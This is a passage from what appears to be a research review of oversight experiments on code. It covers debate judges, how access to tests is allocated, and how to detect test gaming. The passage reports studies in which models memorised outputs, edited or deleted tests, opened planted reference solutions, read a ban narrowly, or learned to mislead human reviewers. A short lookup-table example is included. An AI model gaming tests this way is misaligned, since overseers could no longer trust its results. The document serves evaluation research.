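| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points, not significant |

The scores after debate barely changed, but the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic. About half of the original 14-point gain had come from a prompt that lowered the comparison group's scores. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the logic experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too. For the gpt-oss judge, the simpler prompt lowered the scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read, and debate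 still brought no significant gain.

The results with the stronger judge are the best evidence for the first condition. The debates were identical and only the judge changed, and debate helped less when the critic had a smaller advantage over the judge.

Removing everything after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. For the Qwen3.5-122B programs, leaving those speeches out reduced the cost per problem from about 6 cents to 2. This result applies only to labelling finished answers, and later speeches might still be useful in training.

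### Earlier results

Kenton and colleagues had found much weaker effects in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged by choosing between a right and a wrong answer to questions from nine datasets. In one dataset, which combined mathematics and code, the questions were school word problems and the answers were two Python programs, only one of which produced the reference result.

In five of the datasets, including that one, the questions were text only and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on these tasks, but they often did as well answering alone as with debate. Across the five datasets, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse with debate.

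The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. This fits the idea that a good objection doesn't help a judge who cannot check it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. They estimated that an overseer 400 points behind its opponent in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a game about hidden faults in code. The debate figure is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. The debates were about general questions,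 not code.

In the code game, a stronger model (the attacker) alters a competition program so that it gives a wrong output on one chosen input but still passes the hidden tests. A weaker model (the reviewer) then tries to spot the change. Because the tests miss every successful alteration by design, the experimenter needs the chosen input to show that the program is wrong. Stronger attackers produced working alterations more often, but their alterations were no harder to detect. The 10.0% estimate comes from fitted trend lines. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest reviewers.

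### Why the results differ

Some early successes came from tasks in which only the debaters could read the relevant text, so debate could help by giving the judge information from it. On the three such datasets that Kenton and colleagues used, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the text helped more. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole task and answer, so getting information from hidden text can't explain their gains.

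The assigned positions also matter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy in several earlier experiments arose when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, it was right on 84% of the questions without hidden text. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. With debate, judges rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and overall accuracy was no better than with consultancy.

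In those debates, one side always had to attack the right answer. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a right answer, so its choice to object also gave the judge information. This may be why their judges caught more errors without rejecting more right answers.

The different comparison groups explain less of the gap in results than they might seem to. Kenton and colleagues found weak results when comparing debate with an unaided judge, while the gains of 14 to 16 points came from comparing it with consultancy. But in the three successful pairings, adding the critic's opening to the answer also raised the score by 14.0 to 18.5 points over the answer alone.

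The newer models are much stronger, and their tasks are easier to check piece by piece. A judge can trace a program on a small input. By contrast, half of the 12 mistakes that Kenton and colleagues examined on a set of trick questions involved ambiguous wording. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. A useful next experiment would give current models the same programs and compare critics that must object with critics that may agree.

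### Errors that all the models share

A critic has no advantage over the judge if neither knows the rule that the code breaks. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of ten short functions and had Claude review each function five times. Five of the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found them in every review. The other five each broke a convention of a particular profession. Claude found three of these in every review, found one in four of five reviews, and never found the fifth, an interpolation method that is wrong for interest rates but looks normal to a programmer.

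In a third experiment, four AI reviewers examined five more functions of this kind and found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every review. Claude missed that the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft had been swapped, and asserted that the swapped values were the official ones. Gemini caught the swap every time. Executable tests caught every bug, but their author knew what to look for. Every function had a bug, so the experiments do not measure false alarms.

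Faulty tests can also cause a model's correct answer to be scored as a mistake. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate appeared to make judges much worse at rejecting incorrect programs. Judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks and tests. One task asked for a series with an entry for every day between two dates, including both. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

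An automated review, mostly by models, found faults in 646 of the tasks, and the researchers eventually changed the description or tests of 768. They moved their main code experiments to CodeContests+.

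## Deciding which tests the model, the judge and the assistant may see

Even a sound test suite can spoil an oversight experiment if the wrong party sees it. The four parties are the evaluated model (which writes the answers), the judge, the assistant, and the scorer (who compares the verdicts with the answer key). The evaluated model can see the visible tests while it works, but the experimenter withholds the hidden tests and uses them only for scoring.

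For an experiment on judging code, this allocation is a reasonable starting point:

| Party | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | Can read but not change them | No access | Yes, if it could in ordinary use |
| Judge | Only if a real reviewer would have them | No access | Yes, if a real reviewer could, and then in every group |
| Assistant | Same access as the judge | No access | Same permission as the judge |
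| Scorer | Full access | Full access | Yes, in a clean copy of the environment |

An experimenter may have good reasons to depart from it, but each departure changes what the experiment measures.

### What each choice turns the experiment into

The median program from the first example has three tests, and only the list 4, 1, 3, 2 exposes its bug. A judge who sees all three results doesn't have to evaluate the program, because the results are the answer key. Such a judge also copies the checker's mistakes. If half the programs are wrong and the tests miss a fifth of those, a judge who repeats the test results scores 100% against the key, although 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

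An assistant with access to the hidden tests also leaks the answers, though less obviously. If the assistant is a critic, it can present the input from a hidden test as an objection, and the experiment then measures whether judges believe a critic who already knows the label. Withholding the input from the judge doesn't solve this if the critic objects only to programs that fail, because any objection then reveals the label. An experiment with an informed critic can still show whether judges would use a perfect critique, but not how well an ordinary critic would do.

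The answer key can also reach the assistant through training. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct labels, and it slowly learned to convince the judge. A critic trained this way does not need to be given the label of the answer it is criticising. But developers could not train it directly on a task for which they have no labels.

If the model revises each program until it passes the visible tests, every program the judge sees will have passed them. The results then can't help the judge distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, but they may make all of them look more trustworthy. To measure that effect, an experimenter needs a second group of judges who don't see the results.

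Letting the judge run code changes which skill the experiment measures. A judge who can run the program but has no tests must think of inputs likely to expose a bug and work out the correct outputs, while one who can only read must trace the program by hand. Elasky and colleagues had their judges work only from text, so their results concern reading and checking arguments, and might change if judges could run the programs.

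Hiding all the tests from the evaluated model prevents some kinds of test gaming but makes honest work harder. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared levels of access on software tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by violating them. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to almost none, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on the original tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected output.

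Read-only access to tests is a sensible default when developers would normally share them, as long as the scorer also has hidden tests. The results of the hidden tests should be withheld too, because a model that can submit repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed can adjust its program to tests it has never read.

### An assistant that chooses the tests

Another option is to have the assistant choose the tests. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 short Python problems, each with two candidate programs, and asked for tests that would distinguish them. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, acted as the judge and decided which program was better from the tests alone, without seeing the code. When the researchers just asked for tests, Opus supplied nearly 14 on average. When they insisted on a few relevant tests, it supplied just under two,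 but the judge made worse decisions.

The researchers got a better combination of accuracy and brevity by describing a game in the prompt. The first player proposes a set of tests, and a second player may add to it. Let S₁ be the unused share of the maximum number of tests after the first player's move, and S₂ the unused share after the second player's. The first player scores

2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the added tests change the judge's decision

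and the second player scores the opposite. With a maximum of ten tests, a first player who proposes three sufficient tests scores 0.7 if the second adds nothing. Leaving out the decisive test would raise that to 0.8 if it went unnoticed, but the score drops to −3.1 if the second player adds the test and the judge's decision changes. The first player therefore does best with the smallest set that no further test would overturn.

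In the prompting experiment, Opus made only the first move, so no second player checked its choice. The setup measures how well an assistant selects evidence for a judge who can't process the code. It cannot show whether the judge would have noticed a fault that the assistant left out.

### Training on two tests and scoring on the full suite

Who sees which tests matters even more when tests supply the reward in training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on a weak check makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and the APPS programming problems.

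The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people judged programs. Participants often relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the APPS suite, defined as the two that programs from the untrained model passed most often. They used the full suite, which averages 34 tests per problem, to determine whether programs were correct.

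Ten computer science and electronic engineering students then judged programs written before and after this training, for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They did not know which version of the model had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice. They rated their confidence that the program was correct at one of five levels from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They earned more money for correct verdicts, especially confident ones.

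After training, the students accepted 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although the programs were correct about as often as before. The share of wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, so nearly all the additional acceptances must have been of wrong programs. On problems that both versions of the model had got wrong, false acceptances rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

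The students were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, whereas the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to rely more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, and the student found its error easily.

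To justify the two-test reward, Wen and colleagues compared it with the students' verdicts:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two-test reward and a student's verdict | 0.59 |
| Two students' verdicts | 0.63 |
| Full suite and a student's verdict | 0.49 |

The two tests thus predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student did, and better than the full suite did. This supports using them as a stand-in for quick human checking. But a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in verdicts, so the two tests must often have given a different result from the students on individual programs. If the comparison included programs from the trained model, training may have lowered the full suite's correlation with the students' verdicts, since it taught the model to pass simple tests without solving more problems.

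As a control, the researchers trained the model on the full suite and collected verdicts on 160 of the 250 problems. This model solved more problems, and acceptances and false acceptances rose much less than with the two-test reward. The weak reward therefore seems to have caused most of the harm, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The evidence is limited. The error rate rose for nine of the ten students, but the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The answer key also depends on how well the APPS tests cover each problem.

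### The critique and the reply

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the original paper's experiments. They accept that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people, but argue that faults in the setup inflated the measured effect.

Their strongest objections concern the paper's other task, in which a model answered questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its answers. The training software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the answering model usually had to guess. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could favour convincing arguments but couldn't check them against the text.

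Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts, including by having the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the two reward models used for this task and did not repeat the human judging.

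They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their own control experiment doesn't support that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts were therefore enough to remove the original decline. The missing text does explain why the model could not learn to answer correctly. Overall, the results show that the original finding depends heavily on details of the setup.

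The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, but would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its effect.

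The original researchers replied that they made the rewards weak on purpose, to imitate flawed supervision. They still consider the deception unintended because they had not instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people, though they accept that others may judge this differently. They say they left the story out of the reward model's input because people with little time can't check a long text, and that truncation is common in popular training software.

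This defence is weak for the reading task. The human judges could read the story for three minutes, while the reward model was given none of it, so the reward did not imitate those judges. The paper also doesn't mention the truncation, so a reader would assume the model was given enough of the story to answer.

The defence is stronger for code. The two-test reward was openly described as an imitation of how people had judged programs in the pilot, and the critique does not challenge the students' verdicts. Also, if the control run used the same length limits, those limits alone cannot explain why false acceptances rose so much more with the two-test reward. They may still have made the effect larger, for example if passing two simple tests was easier for a model with an incomplete problem description than solving the problem.

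The result still shows that a model trained to pass a judge's likely checks can produce errors that the judge misses, even when the judge runs code. But the 18-point rise in false acceptances is not a good estimate of the rise in ordinary training, where the reward, the model and the length limits would all be different.

### Choosing visible, hidden and final tests

Visible tests that stand in for human checking should be based on what the judges check, as they were in the pilot. Matching the number of tests is not enough. Wen and colleagues chose the tests that the untrained model passed most often, so these were the tests that rejected the fewest programs. Two tests written by people might have caught more faulty programs.

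A better comparison uses a separate set of programs known to be wrong. If 40% of them pass the judges' own tests but 70% pass the visible tests, the reward is more lenient than the judges, and training on it will exaggerate how easily a model learns to get past the judges. The experimenter should repeat this comparison after training, because the model's mistakes will have changed. The time limit and tools should also match those people would have when doing the real work.

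Hidden tests should come from the same specification as the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks built this way. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements, and each task has a reference program that passes both suites.

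Without that rule, a gap between the two pass rates might mean only that the model failed to guess an unstated requirement, such as what to return for the median of an empty list. Even with a fair hidden suite, a gap does not show whether the model gamed the visible tests or tried to solve the problem and failed at something harder.

How the experimenter divides the tests also affects what the gap can reveal. A random split makes the hidden tests much like the visible ones, so they will expose a program that has memorised particular inputs but may miss one that handles only simple cases. Splitting by difficulty, as Wen and colleagues did, exposes programs that work only on easy inputs. Zhao and colleagues' split exposes features that work alone but not together.

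Hidden tests lose their value as the experimenter uses their results to make decisions. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 versions of a critic's prompt, each on 200 programs, and the judges' true accuracy is 70% with every version. If the chance errors are independent, the version with the highest score will appear about six percentage points better than it is. The experimenter therefore needs a final set of problems, with their own tests, that played no part in choosing the prompts, the models, the length of the debate or the rules for excluding answers. New tests for the old problems would not be enough, because the prompts may have been fitted to those problems.

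Deciding when to stop training needs the same care. Kenton and colleagues point out that on a task without labels, a developer could not measure accuracy to pick the best moment to stop. In their mathematics experiment, accuracy on problems held out from training peaked at 72.6% when the judge had no help and at 74.7% with debate, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Comparing peaks understates debate's advantage, because accuracy fell after its peak without debate but held up with it. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by choosing it from the judge's verdicts alone, and using the answer key only afterwards.

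## Telling test gaming from honest failure

A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is wrong, and the scores don't show why it passed the visible ones. The model may have made an ordinary mistake, or it may have gamed the tests, that is, made them pass using a method that doesn't do what the task asks.

Some gamed programs recognise a test's input and return a memorised output. In other cases the model alters the tests, or copies a solution that someone left accessible. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues such behaviour in software tasks, also includes milder cases, such as a model that added a branch to a date library to suit the configuration in a visible test. A program whose features work when tested separately but not together is a still milder case, and it is debatable whether it counts as gaming.

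### Why gamed answers distort the scores

A gamed answer that passes every test is wrong but labelled correct, so a judge who accepts it is scored as right. How often models game tests may depend on the difficulty of the problem. Models often do it when they are stuck. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally rewrite a test after failing to find a solution. But Zhong and colleagues, who altered tests to contradict the instructions, found more gaming on tasks that had been easy in their original form, perhaps because a model has to understand the code before it can get around the tests. If gaming varies with difficulty, so does the number of wrong labels, and an experimenter who compares easy with hard problems could mistake that variation for a change in the judges' accuracy.

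### The gap between visible and hidden tests

SpecBench's hidden tests combine the features that its visible tests check separately. Zhao and colleagues use the difference between the two scores as their measure of gaming:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The tasks have an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The reference programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) repeatedly revised their programs against the visible tests.

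Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the method for choosing which draft to improve.

Larger tasks had larger gaps. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, measured by the length of the reference program. The body gives 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile of gaps, not the typical run. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

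Models that scored higher on MMLU exam questions had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on a C compiler.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as gaming, because a program that follows the specification would pass both suites. But a program can also fall short of the specification through honest mistakes, and their examples include both kinds of failure. On the compiler task, Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft, a real compiler, had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search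 method kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of query, and the pieces could not work together. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare overall.

In another SpecBench case, the gap between visible and hidden test scores is hard to read as gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had tuned it to the visible tests, so it could not have gamed them. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject, an error its original test suite had never checked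 for. Some compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero, because they failed both the visible and hidden tests.

### The same gap from a bug and from a memorised table

Khalifa and colleagues state directly that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of gaming. The median task shows why. Suppose it has two visible tests, in which the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2 and the list 7 should give 7. One model submits the earlier program that forgets to average the two middle values when the list has an even length. Another submits this:

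```
def median(numbers):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (7,): 7}
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), 0)
```

Both programs pass the visible tests. The hidden tests use the lists [4, 1, 3, 2] and [1, 2], for which the medians are 2.5 and 1.5. The first program returns 3 and 2, and the second returns 0 both times. Each program therefore has a gap of 100 points, although the first contains an honest bug and the second has no code for computing a median.

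New lists of odd length would separate the first program from the table. If the hidden suite also includes 9, 5, 7 and 8, 6, 1, the first program passes both tests and its gap falls to 50 points, while the table's gap stays at 100. An experimenter can therefore learn more from two gaps than from one. The first gap compares the visible tests with hidden tests of the same kind on new inputs, and the second compares them with hidden tests of new kinds or of features in combination. Memorisation usually makes both gaps large, whereas a missed case often affects only the second. This pattern is only a clue, because an honest program can also fail on a new input of a familiar kind, for example by running too slowly.

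Khalifa and colleagues give similar pairs from real models. One program checked for two specific inputs, returning the expected 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], and returned 0 for anything else. Another used a general method to add up how long a poison's effect lasted, but a bug made it miscount when one dose began before the previous one had worn off. It passed the visible tests because none of them included overlapping doses.

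Honest failure would also produce SpecBench's two main trends. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features that might conflict, and a program with 40 has 780, so larger programs offer many more chances for mistakes that single-feature tests miss. Stronger models would make fewer such mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found, by contrast, that more capable models generally game tests more, although newer Claude models gamed less than an older one. SpecBench's gap is therefore probably better evidence of how well models build large programs than of how often they game tests.

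### Tasks built to make gaming certain

An experimenter can avoid this inference by building tasks that no honest program can pass. Zhong and colleagues did this for ImpossibleBench by either changing one expected value in a test or adding a second test that contradicted the first.

On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short competition problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes did the same, but they also wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or functions that counted their calls and returned a different answer the second time.

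With contradictory tests on the competition problems, GPT-5 gamed 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The benchmark measures what models do when they cannot pass the tests honestly, so these rates do not predict how often they game solvable tasks. Some passes may also reflect confusion about what the task required.

In Khalifa and colleagues' environment, a model can pass honestly or by gaming the test. It must write an arithmetic expression that combines a few given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that checks the answer. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, determines whether the expression solves the original problem. A wrong expression can pass only if the model has changed one of the files, so comparing them with the originals detects all gaming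 in this environment.

The researchers used it to study how gaming spreads through training data. They collected 15,599 of o4-mini's solutions that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which were gamed, and trained smaller models to imitate them. After further training with the tests as the reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gamed 96.3% of problems. The model did not learn to game when the researchers skipped the imitation stage or first removed the gamed examples. Keeping only solutions that pass the tests therefore does not make training data safe, because gamed solutions pass too.

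### Inspecting the code and the test files

Ordinary tasks offer no such certainty, so someone has to look at what the model did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of finding gaming on 154 hard competition problems: running hidden tests, having language models read the final code, and checking whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. The hidden tests were 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. People then reviewed the cases that any method flagged.

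Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classified seven as gaming. Three more were heuristics, which are partial methods that happen to work on many of the test inputs. The other four were honest failures, and each failed only one hidden test. Three of these were too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

When the tests were sound, gaming explained an even smaller share of the gaps than seven in 14. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, and five of the seven gamed programs were written for those problems. On the other 145 problems, the reviewers found gaming in two of the nine programs that passed only the visible tests.

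Hidden tests also missed three heuristic programs by Claude Code, which passed every visible and hidden test. In two other cases Claude Code memorised a few outputs and still failed the visible tests, so checking only the programs that pass will miss some attempts at gaming.

A GPT-5 judge that read the code made one false alarm on the sound problems and caught every known case of gaming. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to such a judge. The evidence is thin, because the comparison included only 12 positive cases and some programs that the methods left unflagged were never reviewed. The hidden tests were also a random subset of the original suite. Tests that combine features, like SpecBench's, might add more.

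Model judges do worse on larger programs. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models records of successful gaming, the models recognised 86% to 89% of cases on competition problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In some of the missed cases, the model that gamed the test had given a plausible excuse. One task was to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described this as preserving backward compatibility, and the model checking its work accepted the explanation. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of gaming.

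Changes to test files need interpretation too. Gemini deleted the test script in several *EvilGenie* runs, but only after writing a correct program, apparently to tidy up. In another run, it edited the script even though its program passed the original version. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes how a small coding agent was trained, handles such cases by separating raw signals from final verdicts. For example, if the agent claims that the tests passed without having run them successfully, the system records the claim but does not treat it as proof of gaming.

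### Planted shortcuts

A copied solution may leave no trace in the test scores or the code. If the model finds the reference solution and submits it, the program passes every test and the gap is zero. To detect this, the experimenter needs a record of which files the model opened.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built such records into text games such as Wordle. They planted shortcuts around the games, including source code with an exploitable bug and files that contained the answer, and software recorded each use. Twelve models used the shortcuts in 17.2% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate depended heavily on the kind of shortcut, and models exploited the bugs in 34.8% of runs but edited an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%.

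*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applies the idea to 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, and the system logs any access to them. These are the shares of runs in which each model opened or changed the files:

| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
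|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The researchers call these rates a lower bound on gaming, because the log can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted. The rates are a firm lower bound on access to the files, but a less certain one on gaming. The paper says a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note reproduced in the appendix only explains what the folder contains. Without a warning, a model that opened the files may not have known that they were off limits. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The earlier paper on text games also acknowledges that a model may open a file out of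 curiosity.

Access after an explicit ban is stronger evidence of test gaming, though a model can still interpret the ban narrowly. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. It had already run the solution script when it reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but perhaps not running them.

### How much the rate depends on the task

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight recent models nine *EvilGenie* problems with known faults in their tests. The models memorised outputs or edited the tests in 23.6% of 360 runs. This figure is too high for models in general, because Gomez chose only models that had gamed at least 8% of runs in a first trial, which excluded six others. On problems with sound tests, gaming was close to zero.

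Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench and *EvilGenie*. Together with Gomez's results, this gives four measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Tasks | What counts as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of *EvilGenie* runs | Memorised outputs or altered tests | At most 2% |
| *EvilGenie* problems with faulty tests | Memorised outputs or altered tests | 13.3% |
| Terminal tasks with planted files, no warning | Opening or changing the files | 34.5% |
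| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the task | At least 78% |

A model has no single rate of test gaming, so an experimenter has to measure it on the experiment's own tasks rather than take a figure from a published benchmark. Auditing the tests first should prevent much of the gaming, because a faulty test may reject a correct solution, and a model that has solved the problem can then pass only by gaming the test.

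Giving the model an alternative to gaming the tests also helps. Gomez added a written policy against gaming and a tool for reporting faulty tests, and gaming fell from 23.6% to 5.3% with no detectable loss in correct solutions. The models' reports correctly identified a fault 99.4% of the time, so an experimenter could also use them to repair the test suite. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's gaming rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

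### Labelling gamed answers

Before collecting any answers, the experimenter should define gaming by what the model did, not by its scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this approach in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model cheats if it leaves the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gomez counts memorised outputs and edited tests as gaming even when the final program is correct. The model's instructions should state the same rules, so that a violation is not just a misunderstanding.

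While the model works, the system should log which files it opens and keep the original tests for comparison. Afterwards, the scorer runs the program against the original tests in a clean copy of the environment, then against hidden tests of the same kind and hidden tests that combine features. The usual patterns are as follows:

| What the model did | Visible tests, restored | Hidden, same kind | Hidden, combined | File record |
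|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | Pass | Pass | Pass | Clean |
| Memorised the visible cases | Pass | Fail | Fail | Clean |
| Altered the tests to pass a wrong program | Some fail | Some fail | Some fail | Tests changed |
| Copied a leaked solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Solution opened |
| Built features that work only separately | Pass | Pass | Fail | Clean |
| Missed an unusual case | Pass | Mostly pass | Some fail | Clean |

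The last two rows look much alike, and neither involves a prohibited act, so both belong with honest failures. The patterns only suggest a label. A model can read the code of every answer, and a human reviewer can decide each case flagged by the model, either gap or the file record. Because heuristics can pass hidden tests and some gamed programs fail visible ones, the reviewer should also read a random sample of unflagged answers. Reviewers should be able to mark a case as unclear.

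Each answer needs two labels, one for whether it is correct and one for whether the model gamed the tests. A copied solution may be both correct and gamed, so the experimenter has to tell judges in advance whether to reject it. Judges who see only the final program can't tell whether the model opened a forbidden file, so they should not lose points for missing it.

Gamed answers and honest failures need separate labels even when the hidden tests catch every gamed answer. Suppose a sample contains 100 wrong programs, of which 30 are memorised tables and 70 have ordinary bugs. A judge who recognises every table but only half of the bugs rejects 65 of the 100. On a sample with no tables, the same judge would reject 50. If a newer model games more often, judges will therefore seem better at overseeing it, even though they are no better at finding its bugs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training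 on two simple tests made wrong programs harder for people to catch, which suggests that gaming can also lower judges' scores. Experimenters should report false acceptance rates separately for gamed answers and honest failures, along with the number of each.

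## Security, readability and other qualities that tests do not measure

A program can pass every visible and hidden test without gaming any of them and still be unsafe to run or hard to maintain. Sometimes the tester left out an input that would have exposed the problem, such as the list 4, 1, 3, 2 for the median program, and adding that input is enough to catch it. But a functional test only compares a program's behavior with the intended behavior on chosen inputs. It gives the same result for a clear program and a tangled one that behaves identically, and it rarely shows what a hostile user could make the program do.

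### The safe directory

The program in CriticGPT's "/safedir" example was supposed to open only files inside that directory. It might have looked like this:

```
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

Someone testing the function would probably try a file inside "/safedir", a file elsewhere such as "/etc/passwd", and perhaps "/safedir/../etc/passwd", which leads back out of the directory. The function opens the first file and refuses the other two, so it passes. But it also opens "/safedir_old/secret", which is outside the directory, because that path also begins with "/safedir".

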